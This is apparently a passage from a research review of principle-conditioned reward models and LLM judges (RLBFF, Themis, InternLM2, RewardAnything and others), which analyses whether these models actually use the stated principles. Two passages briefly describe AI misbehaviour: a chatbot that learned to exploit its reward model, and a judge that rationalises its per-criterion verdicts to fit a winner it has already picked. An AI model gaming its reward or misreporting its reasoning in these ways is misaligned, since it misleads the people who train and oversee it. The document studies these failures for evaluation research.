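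The multilingual model is a reason for caution about RM-Bench, because it receives no principle yet comes within 1.2 points of the flexible model overall and within half a point on hard pairs. Most of the flexible model's advantage over the main Bradley-Terry model also comes from hard pairs, so it seems to do better largely because length and formatting influence its scores less. The choice of training data also matters on JudgeBench, where a Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on the English parts of the data scored 73.7%, which reduces the flexible model's lead to 2.6 points.

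The advantage was also much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter version, which beat a Bradley-Terry model of the same size by 1.1 points on each benchmark.

#### Choosing a principle for each category

For the flexible model's main scores, the evaluators chose a principle to suit each category of test. Using one fixed principle for every category instead changes only the principle, not the trained model, so this comparison comes closest to a swap test. A model that ignored the principle entirely would have scored the same both times.

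On RM-Bench, scores changed as one would expect if the model uses the principle's meaning. The original principles for maths, chat and code were "correctness of answer", "accuracy of facts" and "accuracy". Replacing them with "accuracy of information" hardly changes their meaning, and scores fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The original safety principles, "safety compliance" and "compliance with prompt instructions", mean something quite different from "accuracy of information", and replacing them lowered the safety score by 4.7 points.

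The JudgeBench results are less reassuring. Overall accuracy fell by 5.4 points, so at least 19 of the 350 verdicts must have changed. But some of that change looks like sensitivity to wording. On the knowledge questions, where the evaluators had used "accuracy", switching to "accuracy of information" lowered the score by 3.9 points.

The principle for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", but right and wrong answers to a logic problem are normally equally ethical. A model that applied the principle literally would have no preference and score about 50%. The flexible model scored 74.5%, compared with 69.4% when the principle was accuracy of information. It must have been judging something other than ethics, most likely whether the answer was good or correct.

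This result is the clearest sign in the paper that the model can give a confident ranking that has little to do with the principle it was given. That may be harmless when the principle doesn't apply, and results from one category can't show whether the model would do the same when the principle does apply.

Wang and colleagues say they used the principle that best describes each category, but "ethical compliance" hardly describes logic problems. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the principles. If they tried several on the benchmark and kept the one that scored highest, the main JudgeBench score of 76.3% is somewhat too high, and part of the 5.4-point fall reflects that selection.

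#### Training a chatbot

Wang and colleagues also built a generative version, which reasons before it answers "Yes" or "No", and used it to train the chatbot Qwen3-32B. This training raised the chatbot's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, from 44.0% to 55.6%, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to only 47.5%.

This is weak evidence about whether the reward model used the principles. One reward model reasoned before scoring and the other did not, which could explain the difference. Each training prompt also came with a principle, but only the reward model received it, so the chatbot's best strategy was to write responses likely to satisfy most principles. Rewarding general quality would train it to do much the same.

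### How PrincipleBench was built

PrincipleBench is based on checkboxes that annotators ticked while comparing responses for the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. The checkboxes marked faults such as incorrect information, repetition or a reply in the wrong language. NVIDIA had not released these marks. Wang and colleagues obtained them for the validation set, which no model had trained on, and reworded seven faults as positive principles. For example, "contains repetitions" became "avoidance of repetition".

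The benchmark includes a pair of responses only if all three annotators agreed that one satisfied the principle and the other didn't. Its 487 samples cover general chat, science, code and languages other than English.

Both rules make the labels reliable, but they probably also raise the agreement rate. A fault that three people notice independently is likely to be serious, and a response with a serious fault is usually worse overall. The choice of faults also raises the agreement rate. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* list all seven under correctness or clarity, which annotators should consider right after overall helpfulness when ranking responses. Under these guidelines, length and complexity of language should mostly not affect the ranking directly, and none of the benchmark's principles came from either.

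The numbers of pairs and correct answers below follow from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report.

| Principle | Pairs | Flexible model correct | Bradley-Terry model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of expression | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 84 | 86 |
| Alignment with prompt | 59 | 56 | 53 |
| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 39 | 35 |
| Language compliance | 24 | 21 | 20 |
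| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 82 | 79 |
| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 135 | 136 |
| **Total** | **487** | **446** | **436** |

The flexible model got ten more pairs right than the Bradley-Terry model. On accuracy, essential information and prompt requirements, which make up two thirds of the benchmark, both models got 301 right. The whole lead comes from the other four principles, where the flexible model got 145 of 154 right and the Bradley-Terry model got 135.

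Chance could account for much of this gap. The models disagree on at least 16 pairs, based on the results for each principle, and on at most 92, based on their total errors. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, or between 4 and 10 pairs. Two other Bradley-Terry models from NVIDIA scored 89.7% and 87.5%, so a score near 90% without principles is not a fluke.

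If the Bradley-Terry model's ranking is a fair stand-in for general quality, the agreement rate on PrincipleBench is about 90%, the same as in the constructed example. A model that started from that ranking and kept all 436 correct answers could reach 91.6% by following the principle on only 10 of the remaining 51 pairs, or about one conflict in five.

But the flexible model may simply have a better general quality preference than the Bradley-Terry model. For instance, it trained on labels for repetition and may have learned to dislike repetition under every principle. It would then get all 39 repetition pairs right without using the principle. At the other extreme, the same overall scores could come from a model that follows principles on most real conflicts but loses points by misjudging difficult pairs.

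Generative models did worse. RLBFF's own generative version scored 83.8%, below every scalar model, and RewardAnything, which also accepts written principles, scored 73.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models give correctness too much weight because they start from models trained to reason about maths and code. They would then be collapsing onto correctness instead of general quality. The breakdown doesn't clearly support this explanation, because RLBFF's generative model scored 84.0% on accuracy and 84.4% on clarity, and a model that did this should have scored better on accuracy.

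### What conflict pairs would add

Suppose one answer about autumn leaves is correct but explains chlorophyll twice, and another doesn't repeat itself but wrongly claims that cold weather paints the leaves. Most people would prefer the correct answer overall, but the second should score higher on the principle "avoidance of repetition".

Researchers could find such pairs in PrincipleBench without new annotation, because its samples come from a dataset in which people also recorded which response they preferred overall. Comparing that preference with the benchmark's label would show how often the two agree and which pairs conflict.

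There might be only about 50 conflict pairs, but that would be enough for a first answer. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error on 50 pairs is 7 points, which is small compared with the difference in accuracy on these pairs between a collapsed model and one that follows principles.

Other benchmarks instead pair responses of similar overall quality. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, Personalized RewardBench, which tests whether reward models follow a user's own rubric. A collapsed model should score about 50% on it. These pairs separate the models less sharply than conflict pairs do, but they may be easier to find because neither response has to be worse.

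*PersonaFeedback* (2025) used an existing reward model to rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and found little correlation between these ratings and its own benchmark's preferred responses. The same check on PrincipleBench would probably show a strong correlation, given how well Bradley-Terry models do on it.

A swap test would also be quick. Scoring all 487 pairs under each of the seven principles takes 3,409 comparisons. Wang and colleagues report less than a tenth of a second per comparison, so the full test would take under six minutes. The most useful pairs would be those where one response has a factual error and the other repeats itself. The original checkboxes cover both faults, so the annotators' marks already show which response should win under "accuracy of facts" and which under "avoidance of repetition".

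## Themis: training a code reward model with the criterion sometimes left out

Themis is a family of reward models for code, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that Paul and colleagues released in May 2026. The models can score a program by any of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The researchers also ran the kind of comparison missing from RLBFF, training a second version of the 8-billion-parameter model with no criteria in its input. That version scored 87.88% on their benchmark, and the full model scored 89.78%.

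### From a code change to a labelled pair

The training set contains 354,010 pairs of programs. Just over a third come from GitHub commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, each with a short message describing it. The researchers took commits that changed a single file and looked for terms linked to one criterion, such as "memory leak" or "sql injection". They used the matches to train classifiers that found more commits of the same kind. Several large language models then reviewed the results, and the researchers dropped commits with no clear purpose or more than one. For each remaining commit, the code after the change is the preferred response and the code before it is the rejected one.

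A commit has no prompt, so a language model writes one. The model is instructed to write a task for which a competent programmer would be equally likely to produce either version of the code. A neutral task helps because one that asked for fast code would reveal the criterion, but the code itself can still reveal it.

The other pairs come from existing collections and synthetic data. In 54,969 of them, a language model put bugs into working code. Another 37,690 contain code with a security flaw and the repaired version. In pairs from two collections of solutions to programming problems, the preferred program is at least five times as efficient as the other.

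Choosing commits with a single purpose keeps the labels clean, but it probably also raises the agreement rate. The reviewing models rated each change from 1 to 5, and their instructions reserve the two highest ratings for changes that introduce no new problems outside the criterion. A change that makes a program faster but much harder to read would be an ideal conflict pair, but these instructions would lower its rating.

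### Three kinds of prompt

During training, 15% of the examples have no criterion, 20% have a prompt that lists all the criteria, and 65% have a prompt for exactly one. For the code pairs, that is about 53,000, 71,000 and 230,000 examples.

The examples without a criterion teach the model how to score code when a developer states none. Their labels still come from whichever criterion the researchers collected the pair for, so the model learns a blend of the five criteria, weighted by how common each is in the data. Project Themis' *Themis RM 8B*, the information page for the 8-billion-parameter model, calls this scoring by "general quality". Because the model has this default, it is fair to test it by removing the criterion.

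The model learns nearly the same thing from the prompt that lists all the criteria. The label depends on one criterion, but the prompt doesn't indicate which, as in SALMON's examples with several principles. So in 35% of the training examples, the prompt doesn't help the model work out which quality decides the label.

Only the other 65% can teach the model to use a particular criterion, and their prompts are not limited to that criterion. According to Project Themis, each prompt also contains an instruction to prefer helpful and harmless responses, placed before the criterion. Suppose one program is fast but has a bug, and another is slow but works. Given the prompt for speed, a model could reasonably prefer the slow program because it is more helpful, so a swap test on such a pair would be hard to interpret.

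Themis does not test other proportions. Leaving out the criterion more often should make the default more reliable, but it would give the model less practice at using criteria.

The model trained on 110,598 mostly general comparisons before training on the code pairs, so it already had a general quality preference when the code training began, as SALMON's reward model did. It then trained on each code pair only once, so memorising exceptions would have helped little.

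### What the criterion adds to accuracy

Paul and colleagues' benchmark has 8,866 pairs, each labelled under one criterion, and more than half test correctness. Its commits are newer than those in the training data and come from different projects. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with the matching criterion and with the prompt that lists all the criteria, and then the twin's accuracy.

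| Criterion tested | Pairs | Full model, matching criterion | Full model, all criteria listed | Twin trained without criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4,778 | 91.75% | 90.94% | 90.60% |
| Speed | 1,309 | 83.65% | 81.13% | 80.83% |
| Memory use | 289 | 92.04% | 92.04% | 91.00% |
| Readability | 1,499 | 86.06% | 82.52% | 82.05% |
| Security | 991 | 93.34% | 91.42% | 91.93% |
| **All pairs** | **8,866** | **89.78%** | **88.16%** | **87.88%** |

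The full model does use the criterion. Switching from the full list to the matching criterion gained 144 correct answers, so at least 144 rankings changed. Both results come from the same trained model, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gain. The gain is more than three standard errors, even if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap. It is largest for readability (3.5 points) and speed (2.5 points), which makes sense because fast code is often hard to read.

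Yet most of the accuracy does not depend on a criterion. The twin got 7,791 pairs right, and the full model got 7,960. If a developer had released the twin with a criterion slot that did nothing, it would still have beaten every reward model from other developers in the comparison, the best of which scored 81.19%.

Other parts of the training mattered about as much as the criteria. The loss has two extra terms: one trains the model to predict the preferred program, and the other keeps scores centred near zero. Dropping both terms lowered accuracy by 2.55 points, and dropping the general training stage as well lowered it by another 2.09. The prediction term could help the model link each criterion to the kind of code that satisfies it, but no experiment isolates that effect.

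The published averages don't show how well the full model follows criteria, because they don't show why the twin got 1,075 pairs wrong. If all of these were conflict pairs, the full model's net gain of 169 would mean that it followed the criterion on about one in six. But some are surely close calls or labelling mistakes that no criterion would fix. If only 200 were conflict pairs, a net gain of 169 would be excellent.

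Paul and colleagues conclude that their mix of prompts effectively disentangles the five criteria, which seems too strong. The results show that giving the model the criteria helps, but a model can score 88% on the benchmark without them, so the benchmark has too few conflicts to show how well the model separates the criteria.

### Training on one criterion at a time

The researchers also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs for a single criterion and tested each version on all five.

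| Trained only on | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.31% | 58.76% | 70.11% | 62.34% | 75.58% |
| Speed | 74.91% | 82.67% | 66.48% | 60.23% | 69.32% |
| Memory use | 69.97% | 67.79% | 83.74% | 56.31% | 68.72% |
| Readability | 76.56% | 60.19% | 70.61% | 71.11% | 67.71% |
| Security | 78.67% | 60.09% | 73.12% | 58.77% | 87.32% |

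A model trained only to prefer faster code picked the more readable program in 60% of the readability pairs, and no figure in the table is below 56%. If speed and readability usually conflicted in this benchmark, that model should have picked the less readable program most of the time. The general training stage may account for some of these results, since these versions presumably kept it, but they suggest that the criteria agree more often than they conflict.

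The twin's results support the same conclusion. It trained on all five kinds of pair without being told which was which, and it beat the single-criterion versions on four of the five criteria. On readability, it scored 82.05%, while the version trained only on readability pairs scored 71.11%. The extra data must have helped, but contradictory preferences among the pairs would have lowered its scores.

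Speed is the exception. The version trained only on speed scored 82.67% on it, while the twin scored 80.83%. Adding the criterion raised the score to 83.65%, so speed may be the best place to look for real conflicts.

Paul and colleagues report that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than the reverse. Their explanation is that non-functional improvements, such as better speed or security, often coincide with changes to what the code does. Their figures only partly support the claim about transfer. Training on correctness was the best substitute for training on readability or security, but the worst for training on speed. The model trained on correctness scored 59% to 76% on the other criteria, while the models trained on those criteria scored 70% to 79% on correctness. This comparison is rough because most models score higher on the correctness pairs.

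The explanation is plausible, and it makes the benchmark a weaker test of whether a model uses the criterion. If a commit that improves security also fixes a bug, a model can rank the pair correctly from the bug fix alone.

### Why pairs that differ in one respect leave a shortcut

Even if every commit served exactly one purpose, a model could rank the pairs without the criterion. Let $h_k(x,y)$ measure how good program $y$ is by criterion $k$, and suppose a model simply adds up all five:

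$$q(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} h_k(x,y)$$

If the two programs differ only on criterion $j$, the other four terms cancel:

$$q(x,y_c) - q(x,y_r) = h_j(x,y_c) - h_j(x,y_r) > 0$$

The sum therefore ranks every such pair correctly, whichever criterion the label came from, so the agreement rate is in effect 100%. Real pairs also differ slightly in the other four qualities, and the criterion can help the model disregard those differences. That would produce a small gain on most criteria, which is what the researchers found.

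A model could also infer the criterion from the code. Themis scores each program separately, so it can't see what changed between the two. But code that builds a database query from a user's input suggests security, and a solution to a contest problem suggests correctness or speed. If the model relies on its own guess $c(x,y)$ instead of the stated criterion, its score is

$$r\big(c(x,y),\,x,\,y\big)$$

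which depends only on the prompt and the program. The model then ranks programs the same way whatever the developer writes. By the definition used here it has collapsed, even though it judges different kinds of code by different standards.

Reversal pairs, in which the better program depends on the criterion, would penalise both shortcuts. Suppose a program has to check whether each of many numbers is prime. It can test each number from scratch, or first build a table of all the primes up to a million. The table makes the program faster but uses more memory, so the two versions form a reversal pair.

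The researchers describe no pair with opposite labels under two criteria, but their sources probably contain some. Their search terms for speed include "memoize" and "precompute lookup tables", which both save time by storing results in memory. The two collections of programming solutions also supply preferences about both running time and memory use. Comparing existing measurements might therefore be enough to find pairs in which one program is faster and the other uses less memory, without human annotators.

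### Wrong criteria, new criteria and adversarial code

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test the full model with the wrong criterion. Such a test wouldn't need new labels. If two programs differ only in readability, the gap between their scores should shrink towards zero when the criterion is memory use. A model that adds up all five qualities would keep the same gap. Scoring every pair in the benchmark under all five criteria would take 44,330 comparisons.

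The test should use the gap between the two programs and not either score alone, because a criterion can shift both scores together. Themis's loss limits such shifts by penalising

$$\big(r(p,x,y_c) + r(p,x,y_r)\big)^2$$

which is smallest when the two scores are centred on zero. But Paul and colleagues describe this constraint as weak, and stronger versions lowered accuracy, so some of the shared movement may remain.

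The closest test of unseen criteria used versions of the model trained on one criterion and tested on the other four. The results are weak evidence about whether a model can understand a new criterion. Training on only one criterion doesn't require a model to learn how the wording affects the ranking, so these results mainly measure how far one kind of judgment about code carries over to another. The full model was not tested on a sixth criterion, such as "use no outside libraries".

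The readability results give some reason to doubt that Themis would generalise well. The full 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.40% on readability commits that the researchers mined themselves, but 60.94% on 128 maintainability fixes from another benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model of the same size, scored 76.95% and 54.69%. Themis's lead falls from 11 points to 6, and with only 128 pairs the smaller lead could be due to chance. The model may have learned what the mined commits look like more than what makes code readable.

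The paper includes an adversarial test, but it changes the code rather than the criterion. The test uses pairs of correct and incorrect programs with added tricks meant to fool a judge. The 8-billion-parameter model scored between 72% and 75%, depending on the programming language. CodeScaler-8B, a reward model for code correctness, did about as well. This robustness matters for reinforcement learning, but a model that ignored every criterion could also be robust in this way.

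### InternLM2: a prompt for each subject area

An earlier reward model had prompts that were probably even easier to infer. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a chatbot with a "conditional reward model", which is given a different system prompt for each kind of preference. Its developers wanted one model to handle preferences that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta had used separate reward models for this in LLaMA 2. The InternLM2 reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs from fields including dialogue, poetry, summarisation, coding and mathematics.

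During reinforcement learning, the developers chose the system prompt according to the subject area of the user's query, so the prompt was a function of the query, $p = c(x)$. The reward model could usually have inferred it from the query. For example, a request for a poem already shows that the response is a poem. The prompt would add information only if similar queries appeared under different prompts, for example if risky questions appeared in both the helpfulness data and the harmlessness data. It is unclear how often that happened.

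The developers call the prompts "a crucial tool for directing the reward score", but they report no experiment that removes or swaps them. They always supplied the prompt that matched the query, so a collapsed model, which ignores the prompt, could have inferred the subject area from the query and given much the same rewards. Ignoring the prompt would have mattered only if they had tried to change the standard for a given query.

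They apparently didn't use the prompts that way, even when the chatbot learned to exploit the reward model. For each exploit, they trained the reward model on 20 to 100 new preference pairs that showed it what to penalise. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, dealt with exploits in SALMON by writing new principles.

The loss function may have done more than the prompts to limit the pull of general quality. It gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly:

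$$\mathcal{L} = -\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\,P-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^{2} \log P$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the labelled winner. A pair keeps its full weight when $P$ is 0.5 or lower, and its weight falls to 0.04 when $P$ is 0.9.

In the constructed example with a 90% agreement rate, a model that ignored the principle would now minimise its loss by giving the generally better response a lead of about 1.4 points, down from 2.2. This resembles giving conflict pairs more weight, except that nobody has to identify them first. It shares the drawback that mislabelled pairs keep their full weight. It also doesn't train the model to use a prompt that only repeats what the query makes obvious.

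## Generative reward models and judges: does reasoning about the principle prevent the failure?

Most of the reward models described so far output only a score. A generative model writes out its reasoning first, which may help but doesn't guarantee that it applies the principle. The reasoning will at least mention the principle, the model's later words depend on its earlier ones, and a developer can read the text and look for mistakes. But under "be concise", the model could still prefer the four-paragraph answer about autumn leaves and describe it as concise for such a complicated subject.

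### RewardAnything and its benchmark

Yu and colleagues collected 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained RewardAnything on 150 of them and kept the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench. The training data consists of about 4,000 lists, each ranking responses to one prompt under one principle, and is equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

The model was Qwen3-8B, trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 20 evaluations of each list, and the algorithm reinforced the better ones. Most of an evaluation's reward (85%) depended on how well its scores and rankings matched a reference, with larger penalties for misordering responses that were far apart in quality. The rest depended on format, including a bonus for substantial reasoning. No part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning supported the ranking.

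| Model | Accuracy on RABench pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything, reasoning switched off | 73.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

Removing the principles from RewardAnything lowered accuracy by 14.5 points, while removing the criteria from Themis lowered it by less than 2. But RewardAnything without principles did worse than FsfairX, so it probably understates the accuracy a model can reach by scoring only general quality. With principles, RewardAnything beats FsfairX by 10.5 points overall but by only 1.8 on safety prompts. Switching off its reasoning also reduced accuracy a lot, though some of that loss may come from asking a model trained to reason to answer directly.

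RABench has no deliberately built conflict pairs, in which an otherwise good response breaks the principle. Ten language models wrote the responses, and each was told to follow the principle that would later decide the ranking. The responses therefore differ mainly in how well each model followed that instruction. Stronger models tend to follow instructions better and also write better in general, which raises the agreement rate. Some conflicts must have arisen by chance, and they may account for part of the 29% of pairs that FsfairX got wrong. RABench also ranks each list under only one principle.

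This design also makes the removal test harder to interpret. RewardAnything processes a whole list of answers at once, so if most of them tease the user, it can infer that the principle calls for teasing. The version without principles may have recovered part of the missing information this way, in which case the 14.5 points understate how much the principle matters.

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues changed the principle and kept the responses fixed. They used the hard pairs from RM-Bench, which match a short correct response with a long, detailed wrong one. Accuracy was 82.5% when the principle asked only for correctness, 81.6% when it used length as a tie-breaker, and notably lower when it gave length and correctness equal weight. Only the principle varied, so it must have changed some rankings. RewardAnything therefore does not simply score correctness regardless of the principle,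 the kind of explanation that Wang and colleagues suggested for its score of 73.5% on PrincipleBench.

Another principle favoured long responses regardless of accuracy. It is the clearest test, because a model that follows it should score close to zero on the original labels, while a collapsed model should score the same as before. The paper mainly discusses the principles that favour correctness.

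One of the paper's examples shows that a principle can affect the scores even when the reasoning misdescribes it. The prompt asks how to steal a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. RewardAnything gave a serious refusal 1 out of 5, the lowest score of the four responses, because it lacked humour. A response that listed tools for the job scored 2, but the ranking contradicted the scores by putting it last, just below the refusal. A model that scored general quality would probably have given the refusal a high score.

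RewardAnything justified its low score for the list of tools by claiming that the principle excludes promoting theft, but the principle contains nothing about theft. The instruction not to endorse harmful content comes from the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. A developer who only checked that the reasoning mentioned the principle would have missed this mistake.

### Reasons written to fit the verdict

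Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured whether a model's reasoning improves along with its verdicts. Their model writes its own criteria for comparing two responses, judges which is better on each one, and then gives an overall preference. It first learned to imitate a larger model's evaluations. The researchers then trained it with several kinds of reinforcement learning, one of which rewarded only the correct overall preference.

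| Training | Overall preference correct | Verdicts under single criteria correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Reward for the overall preference | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| Full method | 76.68% | 65.75% |

When the reward depended on the overall preference, the model got better at picking the winner but worse at judging by its own criteria. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rationalisation: the model settles on a winner and adjusts its verdicts on each criterion to support it. In the extreme case, it would declare the same response better by every criterion, which is collapse within a single evaluation. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the criterion verdicts could have got worse for other reasons.

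The full method adds a second model that judges the two responses on one criterion at a time and is not given the overall preference or the other verdicts. The main model is rewarded whenever its verdict under a criterion matches the second model's, and reference rubrics also guide its training. With the rubrics but without the second model's checks, accuracy under single criteria was only 56.45%, so the checks account for most of the gain.

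The second model is a principle-conditioned reward model, and its training data is suitable because the same two responses appear under several criteria, with verdicts that can differ. However, those verdicts came from a larger model that evaluated all the criteria together and gave an overall preference. If the larger model also tended to favour its overall winner under every criterion, the second model will have learned some of that bias.

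A correct verdict is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked for advertisements with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred the response that kept each advertisement under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response, but because it used emojis and had the heading "Under 100 Characters". It matched none of the experts' four reasons, while the larger o3 matched three. Both models are now old. Even the best of the 19 models in the study matched only about 40% of the human reasons, although some of its other reasons may have been valid ones that the experts left out.

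### Principles that carry the answer

Some generative models write their own principles for each prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Before training it, they tested whether principles help a judge. They compared no principles, principles the judge had written itself, and a filtered set written by GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy on two sets of preference tests.

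| Judge and test | No principles | Own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help and that good principles help significantly. The first conclusion fits three of the four rows, but Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own principles.

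The way the researchers filtered the principles is a more serious problem for the second conclusion. For each example, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times. The researchers kept the principles that led to scores matching the correct label, so those principles carried information about the label. Suppose GPT-4o sometimes writes "be thorough" for the question about autumn leaves and sometimes "be concise". If the short answer is labelled as the winner, the filter tends to keep "be concise", even though nothing in the question calls for brevity. A judge that follows it then gets the right answer. A developer scoring new responses has no labels to filter with, so they can't expect the same gain.

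The experiment is more useful as evidence about whether judges use principles. Gemma gained from the filtered principles on Chat Hard, so it did not ignore them, whether the gain came from the leaked labels or from GPT-4o's better writing. But in the other three rows, even principles selected using the answers added less than 2 points. Either those principles rarely settled which response was better, or the judges mostly kept the rankings they would have given anyway.

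Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided the leak in *RubricBench* by having people write rubrics from the instruction alone, before seeing any responses. In many of the benchmark's 1,147 difficult pairs, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Ordinary reward models scored about 50% or lower. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and the human rubrics raised accuracy by another 27 points.

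This is good evidence that judges can use written criteria to avoid favoring superficial quality. It also suggests that a judge can fail by writing a poor principle, which is a different fault from ignoring a good one. But each pair has only one rubric, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge would reverse its verdict if a user wanted something else.

### Reversing the rubric

Bagaria and colleagues did test reversals, and their judge's verdict mostly stayed the same. Their counts, for about 1,000 responses each from Gemma and Llama, suggest a fault other than collapse. The last row of the table is derived from those counts.

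| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 168 | 322 |
| "Violated" both times | 824 | 646 |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 | 31 |
| Changes expected if the two verdicts were unrelated | 170 | 327 |

The verdict changed about as often as it would have if the judge had answered the two questions independently, with the same tendency to answer "violated", so the changes are not evidence that the judge responded to the reversal. But a judge that scored only general quality should have returned "satisfied" both times for good responses, and this almost never happened.

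Some of the repeated "violated" verdicts may be correct. Suppose one criterion requires the response to recommend a drug, and its reversal requires the response to advise against it. A response that never mentions the drug violates both. The language model Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked by hand that their meaning was reversed, but that check would not remove cases like this one. A reversed medical criterion can also require bad advice, which makes it an awkward test for the same reason as the inverted criterion from 2024.

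These problems don't affect the other experiment, in which Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy each criterion and another to violate it. The judge ruled the criterion satisfied for 59% of the first group and 40% of the second, so it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It got both responses wrong in 17.8% of the pairs. Unless many of the responses were faulty, the judge, also a 7-billion-parameter model, was evidently poor at this task even with the criterion unchanged. The low flip rates may therefore reflect weak judgment more than a tendency to ignore the rubric, and they may not hold for larger or newer judges.

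A judge can also be too lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a rubric that required a response to defend a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response instead argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it 4.99. The researchers paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek models and discarded responses on which the two judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those cases. A judge that is always lenient and one that nearly always returns "violated" will both have low flip rates, so testers should report how often each verdict occurs.

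*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses a gentler test with ordinary criteria. It reverses the numbers of a rubric's levels but keeps their descriptions, so the description of the best response might move from level 5 to level 1. The judgments should be the same once the scores are converted back. The paper measures the agreement between runs with the original and reversed numbers, and compares it with the agreement between two runs with the original numbers. Agreement was never higher with the reversal in 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the paper concludes that no judge was fully immune. A judge that gives good responses high numbers regardless of the level descriptions would fail this test, even if it never had to prefer a bad response.

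### Predicting the verdict from the principle alone

A yes/no judge can take the opposite shortcut to collapse by using the principle and ignoring the response. To check whether their judge's verdicts would make this possible, Bagaria and colleagues trained a small classifier, PubMedBERT, to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common verdict.

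Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because some are harder to satisfy than others. Few responses will give the exact starting dose of a drug, while most will advise seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse. The classifier's success therefore doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty could explain the link, and ran the reversal experiments partly for this reason. Those experiments show that the judge reacted weakly to changes in the responses, but they don't show that it relied on the same cues as the classifier.

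For a developer, the result matters even if every verdict is correct. A reward model trained on these labels could get most of them right by learning which criteria usually fail. If a share $s_p$ of the responses satisfy principle $p$, the best accuracy without reading the response is the average over the examples of

$$\max(s_p,\; 1-s_p)$$

A model that reads only the principle is limited to 50% accuracy only if each principle has as many "yes" labels as "no" labels. Balancing the dataset as a whole isn't enough. Suppose half of the examples have a principle that 90% of responses satisfy, and the other half have one that 10% satisfy. Half of the labels are "yes", but the model can still be right 90% of the time by answering "yes" for the first principle and "no" for the second.

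This balance is hard to achieve with the medical data because the clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. A criterion that appears with only one response has only one label, so the developer needs a second response with the opposite label.

### Counterfactual pairs for small judges

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, describe a way to produce such responses. The method, called CPA, starts with a response that has a yes/no label under some criterion. It then works as follows:

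1. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another response to the same query, intended to get the opposite label.
2. A different model, DeepSeek-R1, compares the two responses in both orders. The researchers keep the pair only if both verdicts agree with the original label.
3. The small judge trains on the original yes/no examples and on the new pairs, where it has to pick the response that satisfies the criterion.

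After training, the judge evaluates one response at a time. The researchers trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria, including correctness, hallucination and criminal content. They report results in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both labels equally.

| Judge | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained on these criteria | 78.6 |
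| Trained on pairs only | 75.9 |
| Trained on yes/no examples only | 87.9 |
| CPA | 90.4 |

On all six criteria, CPA did better than training on yes/no examples alone, though the gain on safety was within the normal variation between runs. But CPA used nearly twice as many training examples, and none of the comparisons added the new responses as ordinary yes/no examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from presenting them in pairs.

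Of the two shortcuts, CPA's design addresses the one that uses only the principle. Both responses in a pair share the same principle, so the principle alone can't reveal which response satisfies it. But the judge couldn't have used this shortcut in these experiments, because each version handled a single principle whose labels the researchers had already balanced. The 2.5-point gain must have another source. According to the researchers, the pairs show the judge which features of a response decide the label. A mixed dataset with many principles would better test whether CPA prevents the principle-only shortcut.

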